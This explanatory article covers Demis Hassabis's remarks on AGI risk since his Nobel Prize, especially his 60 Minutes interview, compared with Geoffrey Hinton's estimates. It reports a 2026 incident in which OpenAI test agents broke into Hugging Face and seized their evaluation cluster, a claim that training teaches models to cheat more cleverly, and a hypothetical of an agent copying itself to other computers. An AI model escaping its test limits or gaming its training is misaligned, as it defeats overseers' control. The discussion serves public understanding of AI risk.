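# Demis Hassabis's broadcast remarks on the risks of AGI since his Nobel Prize

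## The two laureates and the programmes

Sir Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist and neuroscientist who runs Google DeepMind, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models). In October 2024 he won a quarter of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In interviews since then he has said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the full range of human mental abilities, could be catastrophic but that people should still build it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, shared the physics prize the same week. Hinton had left Google the year before and now warns about AI from outside the industry.

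### Hassabis and AlphaFold

Hassabis was born in London in 1976. He took up chess at four after watching his father and an uncle play, and was beating both within a couple of weeks, as he recalled in Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*. He captained English youth teams and wrote his first AI program, which played the board game Othello, at about 11. According to the Royal Society's *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024), he coded the video game Theme Park at 17, studied computer science at Cambridge, founded the games company Elixir Studios and then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London.

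Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He told Fortune that the aim was to build AGI, which hardly anyone else was trying to do at the time. Google bought the company in 2014, and two years later DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go. By the time of the prize, Google was moving its other AI teams into DeepMind, which put Hassabis in charge of the whole company's AI programme, one of the largest in the world.

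The prize was for work on proteins, a much narrower subject than AGI. A protein is a long string of amino acids, generally of 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and this shape determines what the protein does. Since the 1970s researchers had tried to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence alone. Working out a single structure by experiment could take years, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. AlphaFold2, which Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper presented in 2020, is a neural network trained on known structures to predict new ones from their sequences. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024), it has since predicted the structures of virtually all of the 200 million proteins that researchers have identified, and more than two million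 people in 190 countries had used it by October 2024. The Academy gave half of the prize to David Baker, who designs new proteins, and divided the other half between Hassabis and Jumper.

On the day of the award, Adam Smith, who telephones new laureates for the Nobel Prize website, asked Hassabis whether it mattered that a private company had done the work. Hassabis did not think so. In the call, which appears in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Demis Hassabis*, he said that this kind of research needs a great many computers, so "why not tap into private sector" money to pay for them. The chemistry prize is good evidence of what AI can do for science, but much weaker support for a forecast about AGI or a judgement of its dangers, which the Academy did not judge. The same limit applies to Hinton's physics prize, although Hinton said in his call from Stockholm, summarised in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey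 Hinton*, that he hoped the award would make people take his fears more seriously.

### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton spent most of his career in universities. In 2012, at the University of Toronto, he and two graduate students built a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units) that could recognise objects in pictures. According to Confino's *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (2024), Google bought their small company for $44 million. Hinton told an interviewer from the University of Edinburgh in June 2024 that he joined Google at 65 and worked there half time for ten years. He shared the physics prize with the American scientist John Hopfield for work on neural networks.

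In May 2023, Hinton gave two reasons for leaving Google. He first wrote on Twitter, as CNN reported, that he had left so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that he had no wish to criticise Google. In the same week he gave a plainer reason in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*: "I'm 75, so it's time to retire." Press accounts, including Confino's, usually say that he resigned to warn the public, which his first explanation partly supports.

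Hinton's later accounts of leaving Google emphasise his age. In June 2025 he told Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, that he left mainly to retire, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. He was finding it harder to program and making more mistakes. He chose the precise timing so that he could talk freely at a conference at MIT. A month later, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he called the tale of the honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth "a great story" and "a myth".

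These versions differ more in emphasis than in substance. The later ones are recollections, but there is some reason to believe them, because they contradict a legend that flatters Hinton and the BBC reported the point about age at the time. In both 2025 interviews, Hinton added that Google had invited him to stay, work on safety and say what he liked. He declined because he thought that anyone who takes a company's money ends up censoring himself.

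"Pioneers who left industry to warn" is therefore a fair description of Hinton, although he worked in industry only part-time, in the last decade of an academic career, and was retiring anyway. It does not fit Yoshua Bengio, the other "godfather of AI" whom journalists often mention with him. Bengio has spent his career mainly in universities and had no frontier lab to leave. He is a professor at the University of Montreal and at Mila, an AI research institute in the same city. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks. Hassabis is a builder, meaning a pioneer who warns of catastrophic risk while still leading a frontier lab.

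### AGI and the dangers at issue

Hassabis says a system must have all the cognitive abilities that humans have to count as AGI. He takes the human mind as the standard because the brain is the only available proof that general intelligence is possible. In February 2026 he proposed a test, which The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported as the "Einstein Test". Developers would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could arrive by itself at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

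The cut-off date makes the test meaningful. A present-day chatbot can explain general relativity because its training data contain many explanations of it, but a system trained on nothing later than 1911 would have to invent the theory. Hassabis had told CBS in April 2025 that AI still lacked the ability to invent.

The test has practical problems. Current models learn from far more text than people had written by 1911, so a failure might only show that the system had too little training data. A success would show originality in physics, but not the competence at everything else that Hassabis's definition also requires. He raised that requirement again in February 2026, when he complained that impressive systems still made mistakes in some simple mathematics.

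Other people use the term far more loosely. The BBC's report on Hinton's resignation described AGI as something that "can be trained to do a number of things within a remit", with ChatGPT as the example. AGI existed by that standard in 2023, but still did not meet Hassabis's in early 2026. When someone gives a nearer date for AGI than the five to ten years Hassabis gave on CBS, the difference may be partly one of definition.

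Misuse is harm done by people who use a capable AI system for bad ends, such as planning a cyberattack or designing a virus. Hassabis calls these people "bad actors". Hinton said of such cases, "People are still in charge" (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*).

Loss of control is harm that arises because humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without a malicious person if a system pursues something its makers did not intend and can get round their attempts to correct it.

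Guardrails are limits built into or around an AI system to keep it from doing harm. A developer might train a model to refuse questions about making weapons, or run separate software that screens its answers.

A guardrail that works against misuse may do little against loss of control, since a model that reliably refuses to help a terrorist could still pursue aims of its own. Hinton also defines misuse more broadly than Hassabis does. His list of misuses includes lost jobs and a growing gap between rich and poor, which can happen without any bad actor.

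### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, about four weeks after Hinton's resignation became public, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first three signatories listed are Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run rival frontier labs. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisation verified signatories by email or personal contact, and The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* put their number at more than 350.

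Existential risk is the chance that AI threatens humanity's survival or its control of its own future, and extinction is the extreme case. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Hassabis had therefore publicly endorsed concern about the most severe of these risks more than a year before his Nobel Prize, while running one of the companies developing AI.

Signing the sentence commits a person to very little beyond that. It gives no probability, date or remedy, and signatories can go on building AI. The Center kept it short so that people who found it hard to voice such concerns could do so. An open letter two months earlier was more specific and called on developers to pause work on anything more advanced than the version of ChatGPT then in use. Bengio signed that letter. Hinton told the BBC that he did not think people should stop developing AI, and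 that if everybody in the United States stopped, China would "just get a big lead".

Hinton and Hassabis disagree much more about what to do than about whether a danger exists, and even their disagreement about what to do is not over whether to halt the work. On One Decision in July 2025, Hinton said that many people in big companies were playing down the risks in public, but that Hassabis understood them and wanted to do something about them.

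### 60 Minutes and the other interviews

*60 Minutes* is a weekly newsmagazine that has aired on the American network CBS since 1968. An episode usually contains a few separate reports, each with a correspondent who conducts the interviews and narrates. Scott Pelley, the correspondent for the Hassabis segment, has worked for the programme since 2004, according to his biography in *A tech CEO who may hold the cards of our future*. He first interviewed Hassabis in 2023, and the programme also interviewed Hinton in October of that year.

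60 Minutes' *What's next for AI at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence lab* (2025), the YouTube version of the segment of 20 April 2025, lasts 14 minutes and one second. Only part of it is the conversation about danger. It also covers Hassabis's life story and includes a demonstration in which Pelley shows paintings to an AI assistant.

In a live interview, the audience hears every question and answer in order, and nobody can cut an awkward one. For an edited segment, the correspondent normally records much more than the programme can use, and producers choose extracts, arrange them and join them with narration and filmed scenes. If the broadcast has no follow-up to a striking answer, Pelley may not have asked one, or the producers may have cut it. Narration can also summarise a guest's view in the correspondent's words and leave out its qualifications. The transcript is therefore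 good evidence of what CBS broadcast, but weaker evidence of how Pelley questioned his guest.

Podcasts and stage conversations usually preserve more of the exchange. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* marks the time of each turn, so readers can check the wording against the recording. Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* reproduces a conversation he recorded before an audience at Davos for his *Big Technology Podcast*. These texts are also imperfect. Fortune lightly edited its podcast transcript for length and clarity, after reporting the main points as news in Fortune (2026), and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) warns that its automated transcript may contain errors.

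Some interviewers also have closer ties to their guest than others. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) is a conversation printed in the journal *Daedalus*, in which James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, questions Hassabis.

Hassabis's main interviews since the prize, with those in print marked as such:

- 9 October 2024: Nobel Prize Outreach, Adam Smith
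- October 2024: Axios (print), Axios staff
- 6 December 2024: Nobel Prize Outreach, interviewer unnamed
- 20 April 2025: 60 Minutes, Scott Pelley
- July 2025: Lex Fridman Podcast, Lex Fridman
- January 2026: *Big Technology Podcast*, Alex Kantrowitz
- Winter/Spring 2026: *Daedalus* (print), James Manyika
- 11 February 2026: Fortune, Alyson Shontell
- 18 June 2026: Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jennifer Aaker

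## What Hassabis told 60 Minutes in April 2025

Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind when CBS broadcast its segment on 20 April 2025. He gave up that job in August 2026. According to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026), he handed over the day-to-day running of the lab and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported the move as part of a restructuring that followed delayed models and several prominent departures. On CBS he was describing work he directed himself, which is less true of his remarks since August 2026.

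CBS published a written summary of the segment with long quotations. 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind on what's next for Gemini, AGI, and AI self-awareness* reproduces several more of his answers, including the pauses. Apart from a full transcript, these two articles are the closest written record of what he said.

### AGI, Astra and robots

Hassabis forecast in April 2025 that AGI would arrive in five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. In his opening narration, reposted in Daily SumUp's *Artificial intelligence could end disease, lead to "radical abundance"*, Pelley described AGI as a silicon intellect as versatile as a human, "but with superhuman speed and knowledge". Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human abilities but nothing superhuman, so viewers heard his forecast applied to a more powerful system than the one he defines. The difference may be small in practice, since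 a computer system that matched people at everything would probably work faster and store more facts.

He was less definite about the date in print that month. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview for TIME, Perrigo (2025) quotes him comparing the date to a probability distribution and saying that a shorter wait would not surprise him. Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a profile from after the August 2026 reshuffle, reports that he now expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier that year. That points to 2028 or 2029, slightly before the earliest date he gave on CBS.

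Hassabis told Pelley that AI was on "some kind of exponential curve of improvement", helped by the money and talent that its recent success had attracted. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Hassabis did not say which quantity he meant in the answer that CBS News quotes, so the remark conveys his confidence that progress is fast, but nobody could check it as it stands.

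Pelley tried out Project Astra, a DeepMind assistant that talks about what a camera shows. It greeted him with "Hello, Scott. It's nice to see you again." According to 9to5Google, this version kept details from earlier conversations, which Google's public product could not yet do. Astra identified paintings that 60 Minutes had chosen and, for Edward Hopper's *Automat*, made up a story about a melancholy woman called Eleanor sitting alone in a diner. Famous paintings are an easy test of recognition because a model's training data very probably includes them, along with commentary.

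In one test, according to VentureBeat (2025), a robot had to identify a green block from an instruction that described its colour as a mix of yellow and blue. Hassabis expected a "breakthrough moment in the next couple of years", when humanoid or other robots would start doing useful things. DeepMind was also training Gemini, its main AI model, to book tickets and shop online. This work was the most relevant to the dangers he went on to describe, because a system that acts can do damage without a person carrying out its advice.

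Developers train these systems by gathering an enormous body of text, images and other data, then adjusting the model repeatedly until it predicts that material well. CBS News misleadingly wrote that developers send them "out onto the internet for months to learn for themselves". Hassabis was more careful, explaining that his team designs the architecture and has theories about what a system will be able to do, but does not program in what it picks up from the data, so "new capabilities or properties can emerge". If developers discover what a model can do only after training it, they will also have to wait until then to discover its dangerous abilities.

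Hassabis said that no present system seemed self-aware or conscious to him. He said self-awareness was not an explicit goal of his, but "it may happen implicitly", since an assistant has to understand the difference between itself and others. He advised people to build intelligent tools first and use them to advance neuroscience before moving on to self-aware systems. That advice is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark, because developers cannot easily postpone something that might arise unintentionally.

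He added that a machine could behave exactly like a person without having a person's experience. People regard each other as conscious partly because they behave alike and partly because their brains are made of the same material, while a machine runs on silicon.

Hassabis thought AI still lacked imagination. He called present systems "the average of all the human knowledge that's out there". He told TIME he thought AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that carry a million dollars each, but doubted that it could come up with questions as interesting.

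### Disease and radical abundance

Hassabis said that designing a single drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might reduce the years to months or even weeks. CBS News reported that he thought the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. VentureBeat quoted a more tentative sentence from the same segment, in which he said "I think one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help. He also hedged in TIME, speaking of "potentially curing maybe all diseases" ten or more years from now.

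Faster drug design would not by itself end disease. AlphaFold's predictions can help chemists see where a drug might attach to a protein, but somebody still has to make the drug and test it on patients. Trials can take years, for example when they test whether a treatment prevents heart attacks over five years. The usual estimate of ten years to develop a new drug includes this testing, so only part of that time could be cut to weeks. Hassabis has a stake in the claim because he is chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind in 2021. When Mint later asked him about curing cancer, he said he saw "hard things, but not impossible things".

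The segment's other large promise was "radical abundance", which CBS News explained as the elimination of scarcity. Hassabis gave TIME his reasoning. If AI helps people master nuclear fusion, ideal batteries and superconductors, which carry electricity without loss, he said, energy would be clean and cost almost nothing. Dry countries could then afford to desalinate sea water, and rocket makers could split it into hydrogen and oxygen for fuel. Cheap spaceflight would make it possible to mine asteroids, although he allowed decades for building the infrastructure.

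Perrigo objected that people could still amass fortunes from the asteroids and that land would remain finite. Hassabis conceded that people would have to deal with the desire for power through politics. He claimed that resources would no longer be zero-sum, so one person's gain would not have to be another's loss. He said he had not spent much time on how people would share the wealth and probably should.

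### The risk passage

Hassabis told Pelley that he feared bad actors would use AI to do harm, which CBS News noted was already happening with some systems. He was also concerned about keeping control of AI as it became more autonomous and powerful, and wanted guardrails in the systems. He worried that companies competing for dominance might neglect safety, and said leading companies and countries needed to coordinate.

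VentureBeat quotes Hassabis as saying that the contest "could become a race to the bottom for safety". That wording is doubtful, because CBS News paraphrases the worry and VentureBeat altered at least one other quotation, printing "squishy carbon matter" where 9to5Google has "the same carbon matter with our squishy brains". But Hassabis has voiced the worry on other occasions. Two months earlier he said at a summit in Paris that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it turns into a race, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). Stanford Graduate School of Business also attributes the phrase "race to the bottom" to him in its account of his talk there in May 2026.

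Such a race can happen even if every company would rather be careful. Suppose two labs each need six months to test a new model properly. If one does the tests and the other skips them, the careful lab loses customers to the careless one. Each lab has a reason to cut its testing whatever the other does, so both end up doing less testing than either wanted. A binding agreement or rule for both labs would remove that reason, which is why Hassabis brings up coordination so soon after the race in his answer.

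Hassabis also believed that people could teach AI systems morality. He said the systems "learn by demonstration" and "by teaching", so developers have to give them a value system, guidance and guardrails, "much in the way that you would teach a child".

The comparison has some basis in how developers train chatbots. They train a model to imitate examples of good answers. People or other models then rate its answers, and the developers adjust it to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Neither developers nor parents write out a complete list of rules, and both hope the learner will extend the examples sensibly to new situations.

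Ratings, however, reward behaviour. A boy whose parents punish him for lying may come to value honesty, or he may become a better liar. His parents have years to find out which, while developers have less evidence. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures, Christiano (2026), a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. Hassabis's point about consciousness suggests a similar caution, because if a machine can behave like a person without having a person's experience, it may also be able to behave well without having good values.

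Parents also know more than a small child and are stronger, so they can correct their mistakes as they go. Developers may not keep that advantage for long if AGI arrives when Hassabis expects it. He wanted guardrails as well as teaching, and the guardrails matter most where the teaching has failed.

Towards the end of the segment, according to VentureBeat, Hassabis called for great new philosophers to work out the implications of AI.

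### Misuse and loss of control

The TIME interview, which the magazine condensed for print, covers the two dangers much more fully than the broadcast. Hassabis said there that misuse requires a powerful technology with both good and bad uses and someone who wants the bad ones, from a lone individual to a rogue nation. He saw the difficulty as one of access, because researchers looking for cures need the most capable systems, and any system open to them may also be open to someone who would misuse it. He called this "a really hard conundrum to solve".

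His description of misuse has hardly changed. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) presents a 15-minute video, posted in August 2026, in which he again lists two worries, starting with bad actors, "individuals or all the way up to nation states", who repurpose technology meant for good.

Hassabis described loss of control to TIME as risk from "the technology itself, as it becomes more autonomous, more agent-based". An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. Hassabis said people must be able to stay in charge of such systems, interpret and understand what they are doing, and set guardrails that very capable, self-improving systems cannot move.

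Understanding a system and being able to stop it are separate achievements. An engineer might see in the logs that an agent was copying itself to other computers but be too slow to prevent it. Another might have a working off switch but not know there was a reason to use it. The hardest requirement on the list is that guardrails be immovable. A guardrail against misuse has to withstand people's attempts to get around it, and one on a self-improving system also has to survive the changes the system makes to itself.

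Perrigo asked Hassabis for a worst case. Hassabis said that science fiction had covered it and named the two dangers. When Perrigo replied that this was not a worst-case scenario, Hassabis offered an example: "instead of finding cures, you could end up finding toxins with those same systems". He said that anyone who inverted the goals of a useful system would get a harmful one.

The inversion is easy to picture in drug discovery. A program that searches for medicines might give each candidate molecule a score:

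score = predicted benefit − predicted toxicity

It then looks for molecules with high scores. If someone deletes the first term and changes the minus sign to a plus, the program looks for poisons instead, using what it has learned about how molecules affect the body. The change takes a moment and requires no new chemistry. But the program produces only a design, and the attacker would still have to make and release the substance.

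Some programs can be misused without being changed. One that finds software flaws so that engineers can repair them is also useful to an attacker. Hassabis gave two examples of misuse at Stanford in May 2026, cyberattacks and the design of pathogens, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026).

The toxin example and the ones he gave at Stanford both illustrate misuse. In the TIME interview, Perrigo's question invited Hassabis to describe what would happen if people lost control of an AGI. He never did, though he was specific about what control requires.

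### Cases that fit neither danger

Suppose a company sells AI software that balances supply and demand on electricity grids. A rival is about to launch a similar product, so the company tests its own only in ordinary weather. During a severe cold spell the software misjudges demand and cuts off several regions at once. The blackouts result from inadequate software and a careless company. They are not misuse, because nobody intended harm, and the operators have not lost control in the sense Hassabis described to TIME, because they can switch the software off and eventually do.

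Hassabis acknowledged this kind of failure in an interview with Wired (2025) that June, when he worried that the first AI systems might have the wrong values or be "built unsafely". The race he described on CBS also explains why a company with decent intentions would skip its tests. The race is better treated as a cause of harm than as a separate danger, since a hurried company may also release a model that is easy to misuse or hard to control.

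Harm from many systems acting on one another is harder to classify. For example, thousands of trading programs might each have instructions to sell when prices fall. One sale would lower the price and prompt the next program to sell, and the market would collapse within minutes. Nobody would control the result, even though each owner could direct and stop his own program. A company could pass every safety test on its own model and still contribute to such a crash.

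An incident in 2026 comes closer to what Hassabis means by loss of control. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Christiano, they eventually took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. He thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

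Loss of control is the better label because the agents went beyond the limits of a test without any bad actor directing them. But more than one agent was involved, and OpenAI had failed to contain them. Hassabis's category can include the case if "control" covers what a group of agents does together. A developer who checked each agent separately could miss the danger.

### Self-improving systems and AlphaZero

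In April 2025 Hassabis mentioned self-improvement only briefly, in an answer to TIME about guardrails. He also told Perrigo that an automated researcher able to contribute meaningfully to AI research was a few years away. In his Stanford talk in May 2026 he warned against judging the future by "quite static" chatbots. The Stanford Daily reported that he expected fast progress once feedback loops tightened, with agents that could book a week's holiday across 20 websites or carry out a drug research programme.

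A feedback loop tightens when the results of one round feed more quickly into the next. The extreme case is an AI system that helps build its successor, which then does the same job better. This would make loss of control harder to prevent, because safety tests take time. If a model passes its tests in March and has produced a more capable replacement by April, the March results no longer describe the system in use. The Stanford remarks show Hassabis was giving more attention to the speed of improvement, though the newspaper reported them as a forecast about capability, not a warning.

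DeepMind had already built a system, AlphaZero, that improved on its own within narrow limits. It mastered chess starting with the rules and no examples of human play. In the video on ChessBase, Hassabis describes how AI mastered the game and explains why he worries about AI going rogue.

AlphaZero contains a neural network that takes a position and produces a set of promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then explores what might follow from those moves and usually finds a better move than the network's initial choice. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its initial choices are closer to the moves the search selected and its estimates are closer to the actual result. The improved network guides the next search, which produces better games to learn from, and the cycle repeats.

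This procedure has no built-in limit at the level of the best human player. According to Mint, an earlier DeepMind system played the video game Breakout poorly after 100 games, as well as any human after 300 and better than any human after 500. For someone worried about AGI, this suggests that a system that has just matched people may soon surpass them.

Hassabis has himself stated one limit of the comparison. At Davos in January 2026, he cited AlphaZero as some of the best past work on systems that keep learning, but only in much narrower domains. "Games are obviously a lot easier than the messy real world," he said, according to the text CMSWire printed, and it remained to be seen whether the techniques would carry over. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, quotes him from the same conversation as leaning towards the view that AGI needs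 one or two more big innovations, with continual learning among the candidates.

Chess is easier because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with an indisputable result. A program can also play millions of games against itself without hurting anyone. A system that ran a company or treated patients could not practise like that, and people would often disagree about whether it had done well.

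Language models also get less information from each attempt than AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, did. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, an episode with the former Google robotics researcher Eric Jang, explains that AlphaGo's search suggests a better move at every turn, so its network gets a correction for each move. A language model may produce more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before anyone can tell whether its answer is right. Simple training methods then have to identify which of those tokens contributed to the result.

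AlphaZero also improved only its play. DeepMind's researchers designed the network, the search and the training procedure, and the program could not change any of them. The self-improving systems that worried Hassabis in the TIME interview would also have to do some of the researchers' work. Jang tried a version of this by having AI models run research on his own project. In his discussion with the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, the models seemed fairly good at writing and running experiments. They still had trouble choosing which question to investigate next and getting out of dead ends, where there is no final score to learn from.

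## How likely Hassabis thinks catastrophe is

Hassabis declines to put a figure on the chance of catastrophe. On American television in October 2024, he called his view more moderate than Hinton's. Hinton most often puts the chance at 10 to 20%. In May 2026, according to a student newspaper, Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that humanity had little margin for error.

### The NewsHour and TIME answers

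Amna Nawaz interviewed Hassabis on PBS NewsHour, an American evening news programme, on 10 October 2024, the day after he won the chemistry prize. In her last question, she told him that Hinton worried that systems more intelligent than people "might eventually take control", and asked whether he shared the concern. According to the transcript by Nawaz and Merchant, he called his view "sort of more moderate than that". He listed benefits such as new medicines and new sources of energy, then said that AI also brought risks and unknowns, including how to control the systems and understand what they do. He thought that "given enough time and effort, we will solve these challenges".

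Nawaz had asked about a worry, not a probability, so "more moderate" could mean that Hassabis thought a takeover less likely than Hinton did, or further off. It could also mean that he thought it equally likely but was less troubled because he expected so much good from AI.

In April 2025 Perrigo asked him for TIME whether advanced systems would seek power, deceive people and escape human control unless somebody prevented it, or whether this was an unlikely outcome. "The risks are unknown," Hassabis replied. He pointed out that Turing Award winners were on both sides of the debate, presumably thinking of Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other. He said the right answer was "somewhere in the middle" and that the disagreement showed nobody yet knew enough to quantify the risk. He added that there was some evidence that control might be a little easier than the most pessimistic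 people had thought, but that significant risk remained.

### What expert disagreement supports

Hassabis concluded from the disagreement both that "we do not know" and that the truth lies halfway between the opposing views. Only the first conclusion follows, because when able people look at the same evidence and still differ, the evidence probably does not settle the question.

Controlling AI may turn out to be fairly easy, as one camp expects, or extremely hard, as the other does, and middling difficulty could be less likely than either. The disagreement may be like one between two doctors over whether a lump is malignant. One of them is wrong, but a patient who trusts them equally should still take the possibility of cancer very seriously.

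The patient's position can be put in numbers. Suppose a viewer trusts two camps of experts equally, and one camp puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% while the other puts it at 50%. The viewer's own estimate should then be the average:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50% = 25.5%

The average is about one chance in four, which few people would call a moderate risk for a flight. Almost all of it comes from the pessimists' estimate. If the optimists cut their figure from 1% to 0.01%, the average would fall only to about 25%. To get the estimate down to 5%, the viewer would have to be nearly 92% sure that the optimists were right.

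Some forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a very low estimate more influence than the simple average does. The odds here are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, which gives a probability of about 9%. The simple average suits a case where one camp is right and the viewer cannot tell which. The 1%, the 50% and the equal trust in both camps are assumptions made for the example, so neither result estimates the real risk. But a person who takes both camps seriously will find it hard to arrive at a small probability.

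Hassabis touched on a better argument in the same answer, that control is proving easier than pessimists expected. If so, that is direct evidence about the risk and would justify a lower estimate than theirs, however many experts disagreed. But he gave TIME no example, saying only that quite a lot of things had turned out that way. Since then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which supports the pessimists' view.

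### "Non-zero" and "non-negligible"

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025, Fridman asked Hassabis for his p(doom), AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI leads to disaster. Fridman defined it as the chance that human civilisation destroys itself. Hassabis said he had no number, because one would imply a precision "that is not there", and he called the idea a little ridiculous. But he said the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", which he found sobering. He thought the world probably needed ten times as much research on the risks as it was doing.

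"Non-zero" rules out almost nothing, since a chance of one in a billion is also non-zero. "Non-negligible" means that the risk is large enough to affect what people should do, and with stakes this high, even a very small risk can qualify. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute, gives an example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is 0.001 times the world's population of a little over eight billion. A risk of one in a thousand is therefore far from negligible, and Hassabis's description fits it as well as it fits a risk of 30%.

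He reportedly told The Economist in April 2026 that the risk was non-zero, which is no more than he had told Fridman. That February, at a summit in India, he described his usual two dangers to Bloomberg Television, but Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation* includes no estimate of how likely either is. His colleague Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave a similar answer in August 2026, telling Fortune that estimates of the chance of extinction were "just guessing" but that the chance was "not zero", according to Basir (2026), in *Can AI cause human extinction?*.

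Hassabis is more willing to judge likelihood when the event is specific. On stage in San Francisco in December 2025, he discussed catastrophic outcomes such as cyberattacks on energy and water supplies. "That's probably almost already happening now," he said in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI. An attack on a water system could kill many people without threatening humanity's survival. He may therefore think such an attack is close to certain and a threat to humanity's survival is quite unlikely, a difference that is lost if both are simply called catastrophes.

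Hassabis came closest to making a checkable forecast in the autumn of 2026. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) relays a report that he told a summit in Dublin to expect a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. The warning has an event and a deadline, but the account is second-hand, "serious" is vague, and if nothing happens he could credit better standards.

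### The Stanford remarks

Hassabis sounded more urgent at Stanford in May 2026. The Stanford Daily reported that he called AI a "species-level transition" that left humanity with "little margin for error" over the next decade. Neither phrase appears in the edited transcript that McDowell (2026) published for the business school. The transcript also lacks other remarks the newspaper reported, including that Hassabis has no desire for an AI friend, so the editors may have cut a passage. The phrases are probably genuine, but the only evidence for them is one reporter's account.

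Hassabis's remark about the small margin for error conveys that mistakes would do serious harm and be hard to undo. It doesn't imply that disaster is likely. A surgeon operating near the spinal cord also has very little margin and may still succeed almost every time. As for how often people will make such mistakes, Hassabis says again in the transcript that the future is unknown.

He did say that the public was "right to be concerned". The newspaper presented this as disagreement with people in the industry who call the risks overblown. In the transcript he also complained that some of his peers were "way too certain", and wondered whether some of them had ulterior motives such as raising money. He was explaining why Americans dislike AI, so his complaint seems to be mainly about alarming predictions. He thought the uncertainty was "worrying in itself", but took it to mean that nothing had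 been decided yet. Later in the talk he called himself a cautious optimist and said he was "very optimistic that we're going to get this right".

### Hinton's figures

Hinton was once as guarded as Hassabis. In March 2023, when he still worked at Google, a CBS interviewer asked him about the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He answered, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

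Hinton gave his highest figure in a recorded conversation in 2024, not a broadcast. He said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, a remark that If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* collects with similar ones by other researchers. In the same answer, he explained that he does not usually say so because other people think the risk is lower, and that he thought 10 to 20% was plausible once he allowed for the opinions of everybody he knew. His public figure is therefore already a kind of average that accounts for the same disagreement among experts that Hassabis described to TIME.

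Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI leading to human extinction within three decades. He had previously said 10%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. In April 2025 he gave CBS the same range for the chance that "these things will take over", adding, as quoted by TechSpot, "but that's just a wild guess". Radio New Zealand used the range to advertise an interview that May.

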